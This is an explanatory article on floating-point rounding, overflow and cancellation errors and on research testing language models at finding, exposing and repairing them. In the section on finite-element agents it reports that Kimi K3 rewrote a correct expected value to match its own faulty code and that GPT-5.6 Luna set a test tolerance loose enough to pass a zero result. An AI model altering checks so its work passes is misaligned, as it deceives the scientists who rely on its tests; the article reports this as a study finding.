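# Floating-point and numerical-stability errors in AI-written scientific and research code

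## How floating-point arithmetic loses accuracy

Floating-point arithmetic is the standard way for computers to calculate with real numbers. It stores each value in a fixed number of bits, usually 64, 32 or 16, so it can represent only some real numbers exactly and rounds the rest to a nearby value. The rounding error is tiny and normally harmless, but errors can accumulate, or a later step can magnify them. A formula that is correct on paper can then return infinity, zero, or a number with only the first few digits right, usually without an error message.

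Numerical analysis has had fixes for the common floating-point errors for decades. In *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Goldberg (1991) called it surprising that many people considered floating-point arithmetic esoteric, since almost every programming language has a floating-point datatype. Language models now write a growing share of the code in which these errors occur, including simulations, data analyses and machine-learning experiments. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether the models avoid, notice or can repair these errors. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026) wrote that nobody had evaluated this systematically.

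### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number has a sign, significant bits and an exponent. In binary, 6.5 is 110.1, or 1.101 × 2², so the significant bits are 1101 and the exponent is 2. The number of significant bits sets a format's precision, and the number of exponent bits sets its range.

*Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a toy format with three significant bits. Between 1 and 2, it contains only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. The steps are 0.5 between 2 and 4, and 1 between 4 and 8. Real formats have more bits, but the gap between neighbouring numbers still doubles at every power of two. Programmers call this gap a unit in the last place, or ULP. In fp64, the usual 64-bit format, an ULP is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ just above 1 and 1.8 × 10⁻¹² near 10,000.

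The exact result of an operation usually falls into a gap, so the computer has to round it. Since 1985 a standard, IEEE 754, has fixed how. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the square root must each return what one would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it to the format. Under the usual rule the result goes to the nearest neighbour, and a result exactly halfway goes to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. A single operation is therefore off by at most half an ULP. Numerical analysts write this as

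fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where fl stands for the computed value, ∘ for any of the four basic operations, and u, the unit roundoff, for half the gap just above 1. The formula holds as long as the result stays within the range of the format.

Four formats matter for scientific and machine-learning code. Boldo and colleagues list the parameters of these formats, as does *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019). The last two columns below can be derived from the others.

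| Format | Significant bits | Gap just above 1 | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Whole numbers exact up to | eˣ overflows above x = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | 709.8 |
| fp32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 | 88.7 |
| fp16 | 11 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 2,048 | 11.09 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 256 | 88.7 |

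("Normal" numbers have the full count of significant bits. Below the smallest of them a format may continue for a while with fewer and fewer bits; fp16 gets down to 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ this way. Blanchard and colleagues print the fp16 limit for eˣ as 11.0, but the logarithm of 65,504 is 11.09.)

The two 16-bit formats split their bits differently between range and precision. The designers of the IEEE standard intended fp16 only for storage, but people began to calculate in it when neural networks made speed matter more than precision. It holds about four decimal digits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. Google's alternative, bf16 (bfloat16), has the same exponent field as fp32 but only eight significant bits, or about three decimal digits. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* illustrates the wide spacing with three consecutive bf16 numbers: 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048. Moving code from fp16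 to bf16 therefore prevents most overflows but makes every rounding error about eight times larger.

Even a simple decimal fraction such as 0.1 must be rounded, because it has no finite binary expansion. In fp32 it is stored as about 0.10000000149. In fp64, 0.1 + 0.2 evaluates to 0.30000000000000004, so testing whether it equals 0.3 returns false. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) classifies such equality tests as a separate error type, alongside overflow, underflow, division by zero, invalid operations and cancellation.

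### Overflow, underflow and absorption

A result overflows when it exceeds the largest number the format can represent, and the computer returns infinity. It underflows when it is too close to zero to be stored at full precision, and the computer returns a value with fewer significant bits or, if the result is smaller still, zero. Some operations, such as 0/0 or the square root of −1, have no sensible result and return NaN ("not a number").

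Infinity and NaN are the non-finite values. Infinity minus infinity is NaN, and so is infinity divided by infinity. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one NaN in a matrix turns a whole row of the product into NaNs, and one NaN among a million values makes their mean NaN. Printing the mean reveals the problem. An infinity can be harder to notice because it can disappear in later arithmetic. For example, 5 divided by infinity is 0, which looks like an ordinary result. Every test of whether a NaN is greater than, smaller than or equal to something is false, so a line of code that stops the program if the error is greater than 0.01 will not stop it when the error is NaN.

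Absorption is a failure of precision that can occur without large or unusual numbers. For example, an fp16 running total that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 1 is exact up to 2,048. The next total, 2,049, needs twelve significant bits, but fp16 has only eleven, so the representable values just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Because 2,049 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, the rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the total stays at 2,048. If a program counts correct answers this way and then divides by the number of questions, a model that answers all 10,000 questions correctly will score about 0.205. The total stalls at 256 in bf16 and at 16,777,216 in fp32.

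Higham compared the formats on the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. The computed sum stops growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms in bf16, at 7.0859 after 513 terms in fp16, and at 15.404 after about 2.1 million terms in fp32. In fp64 it stops at 34.122 after about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ terms, a result that took 24 days to compute.

The usual remedy is to hold the total in a wider format than the items. For example, under Intel's bf16 specification, hardware multiplies two bf16 numbers and adds the product to an fp32 total. Another remedy is to split the list in half, sum each half by the same method, and add the two results, which keeps the numbers in each addition close in size.

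Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can affect the sum. In fp16, (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units that work in parallel, and a different division can give a slightly different total from the same data.

### Cancellation: the small root of a quadratic

When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits they share cancel. The result depends on the trailing digits, which earlier rounding has made inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the quadratic equation. Their example contains two slips, so the figures here are recalculated.

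Take x² + bx + 1 = 0 with b = 10,000, in fp64. The formula from school gives the root nearer to zero as

x = (−b + √(b² − 4)) / 2.

The quantity under the root is 99,999,996, which fp64 holds exactly. Its square root is about 9,999.999799999998, which the computer has to round. The rounding error is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³, or roughly an eighth of an ULP, which is very accurate for one operation. Subtracting 10,000 from the stored root and dividing by 2 are both exact, so they introduce no new error. The program prints −0.00010000000111176632.

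The true root is −0.00010000000100000002. The computed root matches it to nine significant digits, while fp64 carries about sixteen. All of the error comes from the square root, which was off by an eighth of an ULP, a relative error of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The subtraction left the absolute error unchanged but reduced the value from about 10,000 to 0.0002, a factor of 50 million, so the relative error grew by the same factor to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

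To get the digits back one has to avoid the subtraction. The other root, (−b − √(b² − 4)) / 2, combines two numbers of the same sign, so nothing cancels, and it comes out accurately as −9,999.9999. The two roots multiply to the constant term of the equation, which is 1. The small root is therefore 1 divided by the large one, and fp64 now gives −0.00010000000100000002. (Nguyen and colleagues print the same inaccurate root but assign it to values of b above 10⁵, where the root would be ten times smaller or less, and a zero has dropped out of their stable root.)

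In ULPs, the first result is about 8.2 million away from the true root. Counts like this soon get unwieldy, so studies of numerical accuracy often use bits of error. Nguyen and colleagues take the computed value and an accurate reference value, count the floating-point numbers from one to the other, both ends included, and take the logarithm to base 2:

E(x, y) = log₂ |{z : min(x, y) ≤ z ≤ max(x, y)}|, where z runs over the floating-point numbers.

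If the two values are identical, the count is 1 and the error is 0 bits. For the quadratic, the error is about 23 bits out of 53. The paper also converts the error E into a percentage accuracy, 100 × (1 − E/53). This makes the bad root 57% accurate, which sounds far worse than nine correct digits. The paper caps the error at 53 bits. Without a cap, the formula can give up to 64 bits for fp64 numbers, for instance when a result has the wrong sign and the wrong size.

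### Hard problems and bad algorithms

A wrong answer can come from the algorithm or from the problem it is solving. *What is Numerical Stability?* (Higham, 2020) distinguishes the stability of an algorithm, which describes how its rounding errors affect the result, from the conditioning of the problem. A problem's condition number is the factor by which a tiny relative change in the input can grow in the output, even if all the arithmetic is exact. For a smooth function f of one variable, it is |x f′(x) / f(x)|.

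The condition number of the small root of x² + bx + 1, as a function of b, is b / √(b² − 4). At b = 10,000 that is 1.00000002, so a change of one part in a billion in b changes the root by about one part in a billion. The problem is therefore well-conditioned. The formula used to compute the root caused the loss of digits, and a better formula removed it.

When b is 2.000001, the two roots almost coincide, √(b² − 4) is about 0.002, and the condition number is about 1,000. If b comes from a measurement or an earlier calculation that rounded it, the root's relative error is about a thousand times that of b, whichever formula the program uses. The problem is ill-conditioned, and reducing the error requires a more precise b.

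The forward error is the relative difference between the computed and the true answer. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. The bad root above is the exact root for b = 9,999.999989, so its backward error is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, or ten million times the unit roundoff u. An algorithm is backward stable if its backward error is always a modest multiple of u. The forward error is approximately bounded by the condition number times the backward error, so a backward stable algorithm is about as accurate as the problem allows. Higham remarks that one cannot expect a better result if the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data.

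Some good algorithms do not meet the demanding standard of backward stability. Forward stability is a weaker standard, which requires only that the forward error be of the order of the condition number times u. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations, is forward stable but not backward stable. Even trivial calculations can fail both standards. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of log(eˣ), which equals x and has condition number 1. For x = 0.0001 in fp16, eˣ rounds to 1, so the computed logarithm is 0 and every digit of x is lost. Programming languages offer special functions for cases like this, including log1p(z), which computes log(1 + z) accurately for tiny z.

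### Softmax in half precision

Softmax is the function with which a language model turns a list of scores into probabilities. For scores x₁, …, xₙ, the j-th probability is

exp(xⱼ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the exponentials and sum used to compute them can overflow. Higham's *Accurately Computing the Softmax Function* notes that even quite modest inputs can cause overflow, especially in fp16. For the scores 12, 11 and 10, exp(12) is about 162,755, which exceeds the fp16 maximum of 65,504, so the first exponential and the sum both become infinity. The first probability is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the other two are finite numbers divided by infinity, which is 0. The correct probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

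Scores of 11 and 11 produce an error that is harder to notice, because the output contains no NaN. Each exponential is about 59,874, which fits in fp16. But if the program also keeps the sum in fp16, the sum overflows, and both probabilities come out as 0 instead of 0.5. If all scores are −18, every exponential underflows to 0, and the formula becomes 0/0.

Softmax code can avoid overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. In exact arithmetic the result is the same, because the shift divides the numerator and the denominator by the same number. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 become 0, −1 and −2, so the largest exponential is exactly 1. Other exponentials may still underflow, but only when they are negligible compared with 1. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) points out that practical softmax code relies on this shift. The shift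 doesn't change the function or its condition number, so the improvement comes entirely from the algorithm.

Blanchard and colleagues found that the shift does not seriously reduce accuracy elsewhere. They also proved that, without overflow or underflow, the plain formula has a relative error of at most about (n + 3)u. This bound is small for fp64 at any realistic n, but for fp16 it reaches 100% at roughly n = 2,048 and no longer guarantees any accuracy beyond that. Higham's *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions* describes the same problem in linear algebra, where the standard error bounds no longer guarantee accuracy for very large problems and low-precision formats.

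Such bounds assume the worst case, that all rounding errors go in the same direction. If the errors behave like independent random errors, a small multiple of √n replaces the factor n, and for n = 2,048 the bound falls to a few per cent. The smaller bound is probably the better guide for most sums, but not for the stalled count of ones, where every lost 1 is an error in the same direction.

### Why these errors are silent

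When a floating-point exception occurs, the IEEE 754 default is to return infinity, NaN or a tiny number, set a status flag, and continue. Few programs read the flags. Boldo and colleagues call checking them without a large loss of speed "an almost hopeless task" on modern processors, which work on many instructions at once.

The flags would help little with cancellation anyway. The only one that applies records an inexact result, and nearly every calculation sets it. In the quadratic example, the subtraction that exposes the earlier rounding error is itself exact, so it sets no flag.

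The loss of accuracy also depends on the input. In every row of the following table, the same code uses the standard quadratic formula in fp64 to compute the smaller-magnitude root of x² + bx + 1.

| b | True small root | Formula in fp64 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.381966… | −0.381966… | below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | −1.00000001 × 10⁻⁴ | −1.0000000111 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁶ | −1.000000 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.0000076 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
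| 10⁸ | −1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | −7.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 25% |
| 10⁹ | −1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 100% |

A programmer who tests the function at b = 3 or b = 5 sees full accuracy. At b = 10,000 the error is still within the tolerance of many automatic tests. At b = 10⁸ the answer has the right sign and about the right size, so a programmer who doesn't already know the root has no reason to suspect it. Softmax in fp16 similarly gives correct results for a list of small scores but fails once a score exceeds 11.09. Boldo and colleagues note that overflow, underflow and total loss of accuracy are relatively rare in fp64 but can occur very quickly in small formats.

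Software that monitors a program for numerical problems detects only some losses of accuracy. Taldir and colleagues ran two such tools on the same short programs. The first checks each instruction for exceptional events, and the second compares results with a more precise calculation. On some inputs, the first tool reported no problems while the second measured 26 to 62 bits of error. The first tool also flagged cancellations that had not harmed the output.

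These errors are also hard to find by reading the code, since the stable and unstable versions are both correct algebra. In version 1.4.1 of SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, the softmax function subtracts the maximum, as it should, but then avoids the division by moving the logarithm of the sum into the exponent. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this form has a worse error bound than the form that divides. Higham tried both forms in fp16 on 2,000 vectors from a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the probabilities from the division-free form added up to 1 less accurately.

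## Tests of whether models recognise numerical errors in code

InterFLOPBench, the benchmark for which Taldir and colleagues defined their error types, tests whether language models can find numerical errors by reading code, which requires working out how large each intermediate value will be and where rounding will do damage. It contains 90 short C functions, called kernels, and 1,130 samples, each of which pairs a kernel with particular inputs. The model must name every error that will occur, without running the code: cancellation, an unsafe comparison, division by zero, overflow, underflow or NaN. If there is none, the correct answer is "no error".

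One kernel returns NaN only if cos(x) ≤ y, so a model has to estimate a cosine to answer. The task is easier than reviewing real code in one respect, because the model is given an input and doesn't have to find one that triggers the failure. Nguyen and colleagues tested separately whether models can find such inputs.

The correct labels come from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a program while it runs. *Agentic AI for Floating-Point Error Detection* (Defour, Taldir and colleagues, 2026) gives the label counts for a slightly larger version of the benchmark, with 93 kernels and 1,150 samples. "No error" occurs 478 times, comparison 255, cancellation 214, overflow 153, underflow 88, division by zero 70 and NaN 57. So 672 samples, or 58%, contain at least one error, and some contain several.

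### How the benchmark scores an answer

Because a sample can have several labels, Taldir and colleagues count labels rather than samples. A true positive (TP) is a correct label that the model names, a false positive (FP) is a label that it names wrongly, and a false negative (FN) is a correct label that it leaves out. The F1-score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If a function computes exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1) in fp64 with x = 1,000, the exponential overflows and the division then gives NaN, so the correct labels are overflow and NaN. A model that answers "overflow and division by zero" has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so its score is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

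The overall score pools the counts from all samples before applying the formula. If the same model correctly answers "no error" for x = 1, the pooled counts are two true positives, one false positive and one false negative, and F1 rises to 0.67. Because "no error" counts as a label, a false alarm on a clean sample counts as two mistakes, a false positive for the wrong label and a false negative for the missing "no error". For the same reason, a program that always answered "no error" would score about 0.39 on the 1,150 samples rather than zero.

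### Results by error type, model and prompt

Taldir and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best scored above 0.90. Qwen 3 32b, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4 Reasoning, DeepSeek R1T2 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models all scored above 0.88. The average across all models was 0.83 for division by zero, but only 0.65 for underflow and 0.62 for cancellation. A division by zero is often visible in a single line, whereas underflow and cancellation depend on the relative size of values or on rounding that builds up over many loop iterations.

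The models also tended to miss overflow in intermediate steps, checking whether the input and the final result fit in the format but not the values in between. The hypotenuse formula √(x² + y²) can overflow in this way. For x = 3 × 10²⁰⁰ and y = 4 × 10²⁰⁰, the answer is 5 × 10²⁰⁰, which fits in fp64, but x² is 9 × 10⁴⁰⁰, which overflows, so the code returns infinity. One case that models failed computes the square of expm1(x), the library function for eˣ − 1. At x = 400 that function is about 5 × 10¹⁷³, and its square is out of range.

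Larger and newer models, and those explicitly trained in step-by-step reasoning, did better on these harder types. Phi 4 Reasoning, with only 14 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o. Taldir and colleagues conclude that multi-step numerical reasoning matters more than having seen a lot of code. That is plausible, but some kernels are textbook examples that were probably in the models' training data, so recall may account for part of the scores. The reasoning models also used more tokens, 5,000 to 10,000 per sample compared with 500 to 1,000 for the others.

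The team compared three prompts and found that precise definitions of the error types raised F1 by up to 0.19 for reasoning models. The best prompt also asked for a detailed explanation, which added another 0.03 for reasoning models and 0.19 for the rest. Some of the gain from the definitions may have little to do with numerical skill, because they specify what the benchmark counts as a cancellation, for example. In an early stage of the project with five models, Saeed and Taldir (2025), in *Detection of Numerical Bugs using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, had already found that simplified prompts made results substantially worse. They also tried pipelines that combined several calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash by voting or by dividing the work. These pipelines helped mid-tier models, but the choice of model mattered most.

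The newest models that Taldir and colleagues name are Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of both and would probably score higher on InterFLOPBench. It is hard to guess how much higher, because the benchmark's labels become a problem near the top of the scale.

### Disputed labels

The gpt-oss-120b model and FPChecker's standard configuration gave different results on 86 of the 1,130 samples. Taldir and colleagues checked these by hand, with help from a second tool, Herbgrind, and found that the model was right in 28 cases and FPChecker in 58. FPChecker's 28 errors had three causes. Its test for cancellation did not cover fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. It flagged floating-point numbers compared with "equal" but not with "not equal". It also did not monitor C's mathematical library, so it could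 miss an invalid argument to a library function.

The team corrected the labels for all three causes, and the published scores use the corrected version. However, the team found the mistakes by checking where one strong model disagreed with the tool. Where both made the same mistake, the wrong label remains and counts in that model's favour.

A deeper problem is that the labels record whether an event occurred during the run, not whether the result is wrong. If a program subtracts 1,000,000 from 1,000,001, nearly all the leading digits cancel, but both numbers are exact and so is the answer. Herbgrind, which measures the error in the output, showed that most of the cancellations in the benchmark were harmless in this way. The benchmark still counts them as errors, so a model that correctly judges one harmless loses a point.

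Conversely, the samples where FPChecker missed a loss of 26 to 62 bits are labelled "no error". They include log(1 + x) for tiny x and a formula by Siegfried Rump that is notorious for its rounding errors. Taldir and colleagues deliberately kept these labels, because changing them would have mixed two different questions in one benchmark. They note that models which flag such code are marked wrong even though they have found arguably the most dangerous errors. This makes the 0.62 figure for cancellation hard to interpret. Some of the shortfall is poor reasoning, and some may come from models that flagged real losses of accuracy, as a scientist would want.

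### NaNs planted in a simulation code

The kernels are short, so Taldir and colleagues also tested whether models can find an error in a large file. They used LULESH, a shock-wave simulation program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that is often used as a test case in high-performance computing. They inserted a line into the function that computes accelerations, replacing the reciprocal of a mass with (a − a)/(a − a). This is 0/0 for any finite a, so every acceleration becomes NaN. The file and prompt together came to about 60,000 tokens.

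Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 Flash all found the NaN. In a second version, the planted expression was (a + b)/(c + d), with constants chosen so that both sums were zero, and all three models found the NaN again. In a third version, the program computed a, b, c and d instead of using constants. Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Flash still found the NaN, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a division by zero because it identified the zero denominator but not the zero numerator.

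Eight correct answers out of nine show that these models can find one bad line in a long file. But no competent programmer would write (a − a)/(a − a), and it fails for every input, so it is much easier to spot than a formula that loses significant digits when b exceeds 10,000. Every version also contained a planted NaN, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would report a problem in the original file.

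### From benchmark scores to real code

False alarms matter because most real code is not like the benchmark. The following calculation uses assumed rates to illustrate this. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 samples, finds 90% of the faulty ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean ones. In one case, 58% of the samples are faulty, as in InterFLOPBench, and in the other, 2% are.

| | 58% faulty | 2% faulty |
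|---|---|---|
| Faulty samples | 580 | 20 |
| Faulty samples found (90%) | 522 | 18 |
| Clean samples | 420 | 980 |
| False alarms (10%) | 42 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right (precision) | 93% | 16% |
| F1, counting only "faulty" or "clean" | 0.91 | 0.26 |

The model performs equally well in both columns. In the second column, about five in six alarms are false, and a researcher who follows up every one may well stop reading them.

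The 2% is a guess. The nearest figure in the literature on machine-learning software is from *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025), which attributes 1,530 bug reports, or 5.95% of the total, to numerical stability and precision. That is a share of reported bugs, not of code, and it excludes errors that nobody noticed.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) shows a similar drop on real code. The tool uses a small local model, Qwen3-8B, to check scientific Python code for 66 error patterns, 10 of them numerical. In published research code, it found one of the numerical patterns, an exact equality test between floating-point numbers. Accuracy was 97.7% on test files written for the patterns. On code from 38 published papers, only 62% of the alarms were right, even though Samsonau had used that set to refine the patterns, and on a fresh set of 35 papers, 54% were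 right. These figures cover all 66 patterns. Another language model judged which alarms were right, and nobody counted the errors the tool missed. Samsonau attributes the drop to real code being more varied than the curated test files, and base rates probably contribute too.

Current models raise false alarms on short general-purpose programs less often than the 10% in the illustration. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, matched pairs of correct and buggy programs in Python and Java. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. If those rates held for numerical errors, and 2% of samples were faulty, about 35% of alarms would be correct. Those rates may well not hold, because the bugs were mostly ordinary programming mistakes and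 made the programs fail their tests, which cancellation often doesn't do.

Farrag was repeating an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), in which older models rejected far more correct code and more elaborate prompts increased these false rejections. In Farrag's data, asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict raised false rejections from 3.7% to 5.9%. On InterFLOPBench, by contrast, asking for an explanation helped. The request for a fix may explain the difference, because it implies that something is broken. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models that review hardware designs, asking for the reasoning before the verdict also helped, more than any other change tested. Even so, according to Farrag's summary of that study, the twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, though all but one missed at most 3.5% of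 the buggy ones.

Both of these newer studies had label problems like those in InterFLOPBench. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. In *RTLReviewBench*, unaudited simulation results made the models appear to have a weakness they did not have, and planted bugs hid some real weaknesses. The result for planted bugs is a reason to interpret the LULESH test cautiously.

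### Models that can run code and tools

A model that can run the code can compute a cosine instead of estimating it. Defour and colleagues connected models to Verificarlo, a compiler that can rerun a program many times with small random changes to the rounding. Digits that vary between runs are unreliable. They tried it on Kahan summation, a method that tracks the part lost in each addition and adds it back in the next. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did 30 runs and reported a standard deviation of 5.55 × 10⁻¹³ around a mean of about 508, which is roughly 14.5 reliable digits. Qwen 3.5 9b, a small local model, also concluded that the code was stable. But it gave no standard deviation and put the accuracy at "typically 15–16" digits, which looks more like a general fact about fp64 than a result for this program.

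A second demonstration went less well. The program counts the zeros of a function related to the Riemann zeta function by looking for sign changes on a grid. With a step of 0.1 it found 137,931 zeros, and with a step of 0.01 it found the correct 138,069. The coarse grid had missed pairs of zeros that lie close together, an error unrelated to rounding. The output from Qwen 3.5, which had a tool for probing the mathematics, gave this explanation, but the next sentence added that numerical noise of about 10⁻¹² was flipping signs. The analysis took 69 minutes on a local machine. Two demonstrations are too few to give a success rate, but the second shows that a model can have the right evidence and still attribute an unrelated error to floating-point arithmetic.

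Larger and more recent evidence comes from finite-element code, which computes how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked 15 models to write tests for 17 finite-element tasks without running any code. A test counted as a success only if it accepted the correct program and rejected all the faulty ones chosen for it. Success rates ranged from 34.7% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 at writing the code itself but scored only 49.9% on the tests, so a model that writes numerical code well may still be poor at recognising errors in it. The tasks cover numerical mistakes in general, such as a wrong derivative, and do not test rounding errors separately.

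Hamdi and colleagues also let six models run and revise their code, then studied the 249 incorrect submissions. Other language models classified the flaws in the agents' checks. In 73% of cases the agent had tested too few situations, and in 70% it had relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also have. In 28.5% the test and the code contained the same mistake. Some rarer failures involved numerical accuracy more directly. GPT-5.6 Luna set a test's tolerance larger than the displacement being checked, so a program that returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 had a correct expected value for a stress, but when its code gave a different result, it replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the code.

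Checking improved when a second agent did it. Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra as the coder with Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, which worked from the task description and a compiled program and never saw the source code. Of 85 submissions, 79 were correct, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed. The experiment was exploratory, and the pair may have benefited from using more computation than a single attempt. In one exchange, though, the tester found errors that a comparison with an exact solution had missed. Fable's first program for a stretched elastic sheet agreed with that solution to within 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, seven of its 15 tests failed. The program had a wrong derivative and an error in the matrix that guides its solver.

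## Tests of whether models can expose and repair unstable formulas

A programmer who suspects that a formula is unstable needs to find an input on which it fails and then write a better formula. InterFLOPBench supplied the inputs and included no repair tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on both tasks and compared them with two older tools: FPGen, which searches for inputs that cause large errors, and Herbie, which rewrites formulas to make them more accurate.

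The earlier version of the study tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi 4, on 2,470 formulas. The latest version included Claude Opus 4.8, used 2,037 formulas, and checked whether a rewritten formula still computed the same function. The models roughly tied with Herbie in the earlier version but were well behind it in the latest.

### How FPGen searches for bad inputs

Large floating-point errors usually occur only for unlikely combinations of inputs. In *Efficient Generation of Error-Inducing Floating-Point Inputs via Symbolic Execution*, Guo and Rubio-González (2020) give the example of adding −98, −1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, 98 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ in that order. Rounding removes the second number, because fp64 numbers near 98 are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart. Then −98 and 98 cancel, and the program returns 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true sum is −10⁻¹⁶, so the result has the wrong sign and a relative error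 of 12.

Random search rarely finds a combination of inputs that exposes an error. Guo and Rubio-González ran more than half a million random arrays through each of three summation programs and saw no error. One reason is that they drew the inputs from the fp32 numbers between −100 and 100, which fp64 usually has enough bits to add exactly.

FPGen searches directly for inputs that cause absorption or cancellation. It inserts two tests after an addition or subtraction in the program's main loop. The absorption test succeeds if the operands' exponents differ by at least 32, so that the smaller operand loses most of its bits. The cancellation test succeeds if the result's exponent is at least 40 below that of the larger operand. FPGen then applies symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions under which the program takes each branch. A constraint solver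 looks for inputs that meet the conditions for one of the tests to succeed.

FPGen fixes some inputs at values from a random search and solves only for the rest, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the solver runs out of time, FPGen halves the number of unknowns. It runs every input it finds in both fp64 and a higher precision, and keeps the one with the largest relative error. It exposed an error in 20 of 21 routines for sums, matrices and statistics, compared with 13 for the best earlier tool.

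Error-inducing inputs remain hard for conventional tools to find. *A Mathematics-Guided Approach to Floating-Point Error Detection* (2025) reports that the search tool FPCC found them for only 29 of 88 functions, because they lie in extremely narrow ranges. In one case, running FPCC for about 100 times as long didn't help.

### Models as a replacement for the solver

Nguyen and colleagues translated the same 21 routines from C into Python and replaced FPGen's solver with a language model. The prompt contained the code, the values of the fixed inputs, and the best input so far with its error. The model proposed new values, the program measured the error, and the next prompt included any improvement. Each model had one hour per routine, while FPGen's figures come from two-hour runs.

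In the earlier version, the best model beat FPGen on nine routines, FPGen beat every model on nine, and three were about level. These are some of the largest relative errors found:

| Routine | Best model | FPGen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kurtosis | 0.67 (Phi 4) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.9 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QR decomposition | 6.0 × 10²² (gpt-oss) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
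| Dot product | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ (gpt-oss) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted variance | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ (all six) | 0.076 |
| Sum of a vector | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ (all six) | 1.0 |

The models did best on long statistical formulas, where very uneven weights and values can cause errors at several steps. They did worst on plain sums and products, which need an exact match between large terms. On seven of the 21 routines, all six models ended with the same error to five digits. The most likely explanation is that none improved on their shared starting input. One of those seven still counts as a win for the models, because the starting input had an error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and FPGen found no error.

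The table in the latest version shows the models ahead on ten routines, FPGen ahead on seven, and the two about level on four, although the text reports that each was ahead on nine.

### What an error of 10²² means

Relative error divides by the true value, so it can become enormous when the true value is close to zero. To avoid dividing by zero, Guo and Rubio-González replace any true value smaller than 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest normal fp32 number, with that number. If Nguyen and colleagues kept this rule, the relative error of 6.0 × 10²² in the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones, corresponds to an absolute error of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about three ULPs for a number just above 1. The exact entry was zero or nearly zero, and the program returned a small rounding error.

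A result from the latest version supports this reading. For the sum of a vector, the largest error Opus 4.8 found was 1.2089 × 10²⁴, or 2⁸⁰. The gap between fp64 numbers just below 100 is 2⁻⁴⁶ and the floor in the error formula is 2⁻¹²⁶, so their ratio is exactly 2⁸⁰. Opus therefore seems to have found numbers whose true sum is zero and whose computed sum is off by a single rounding step.

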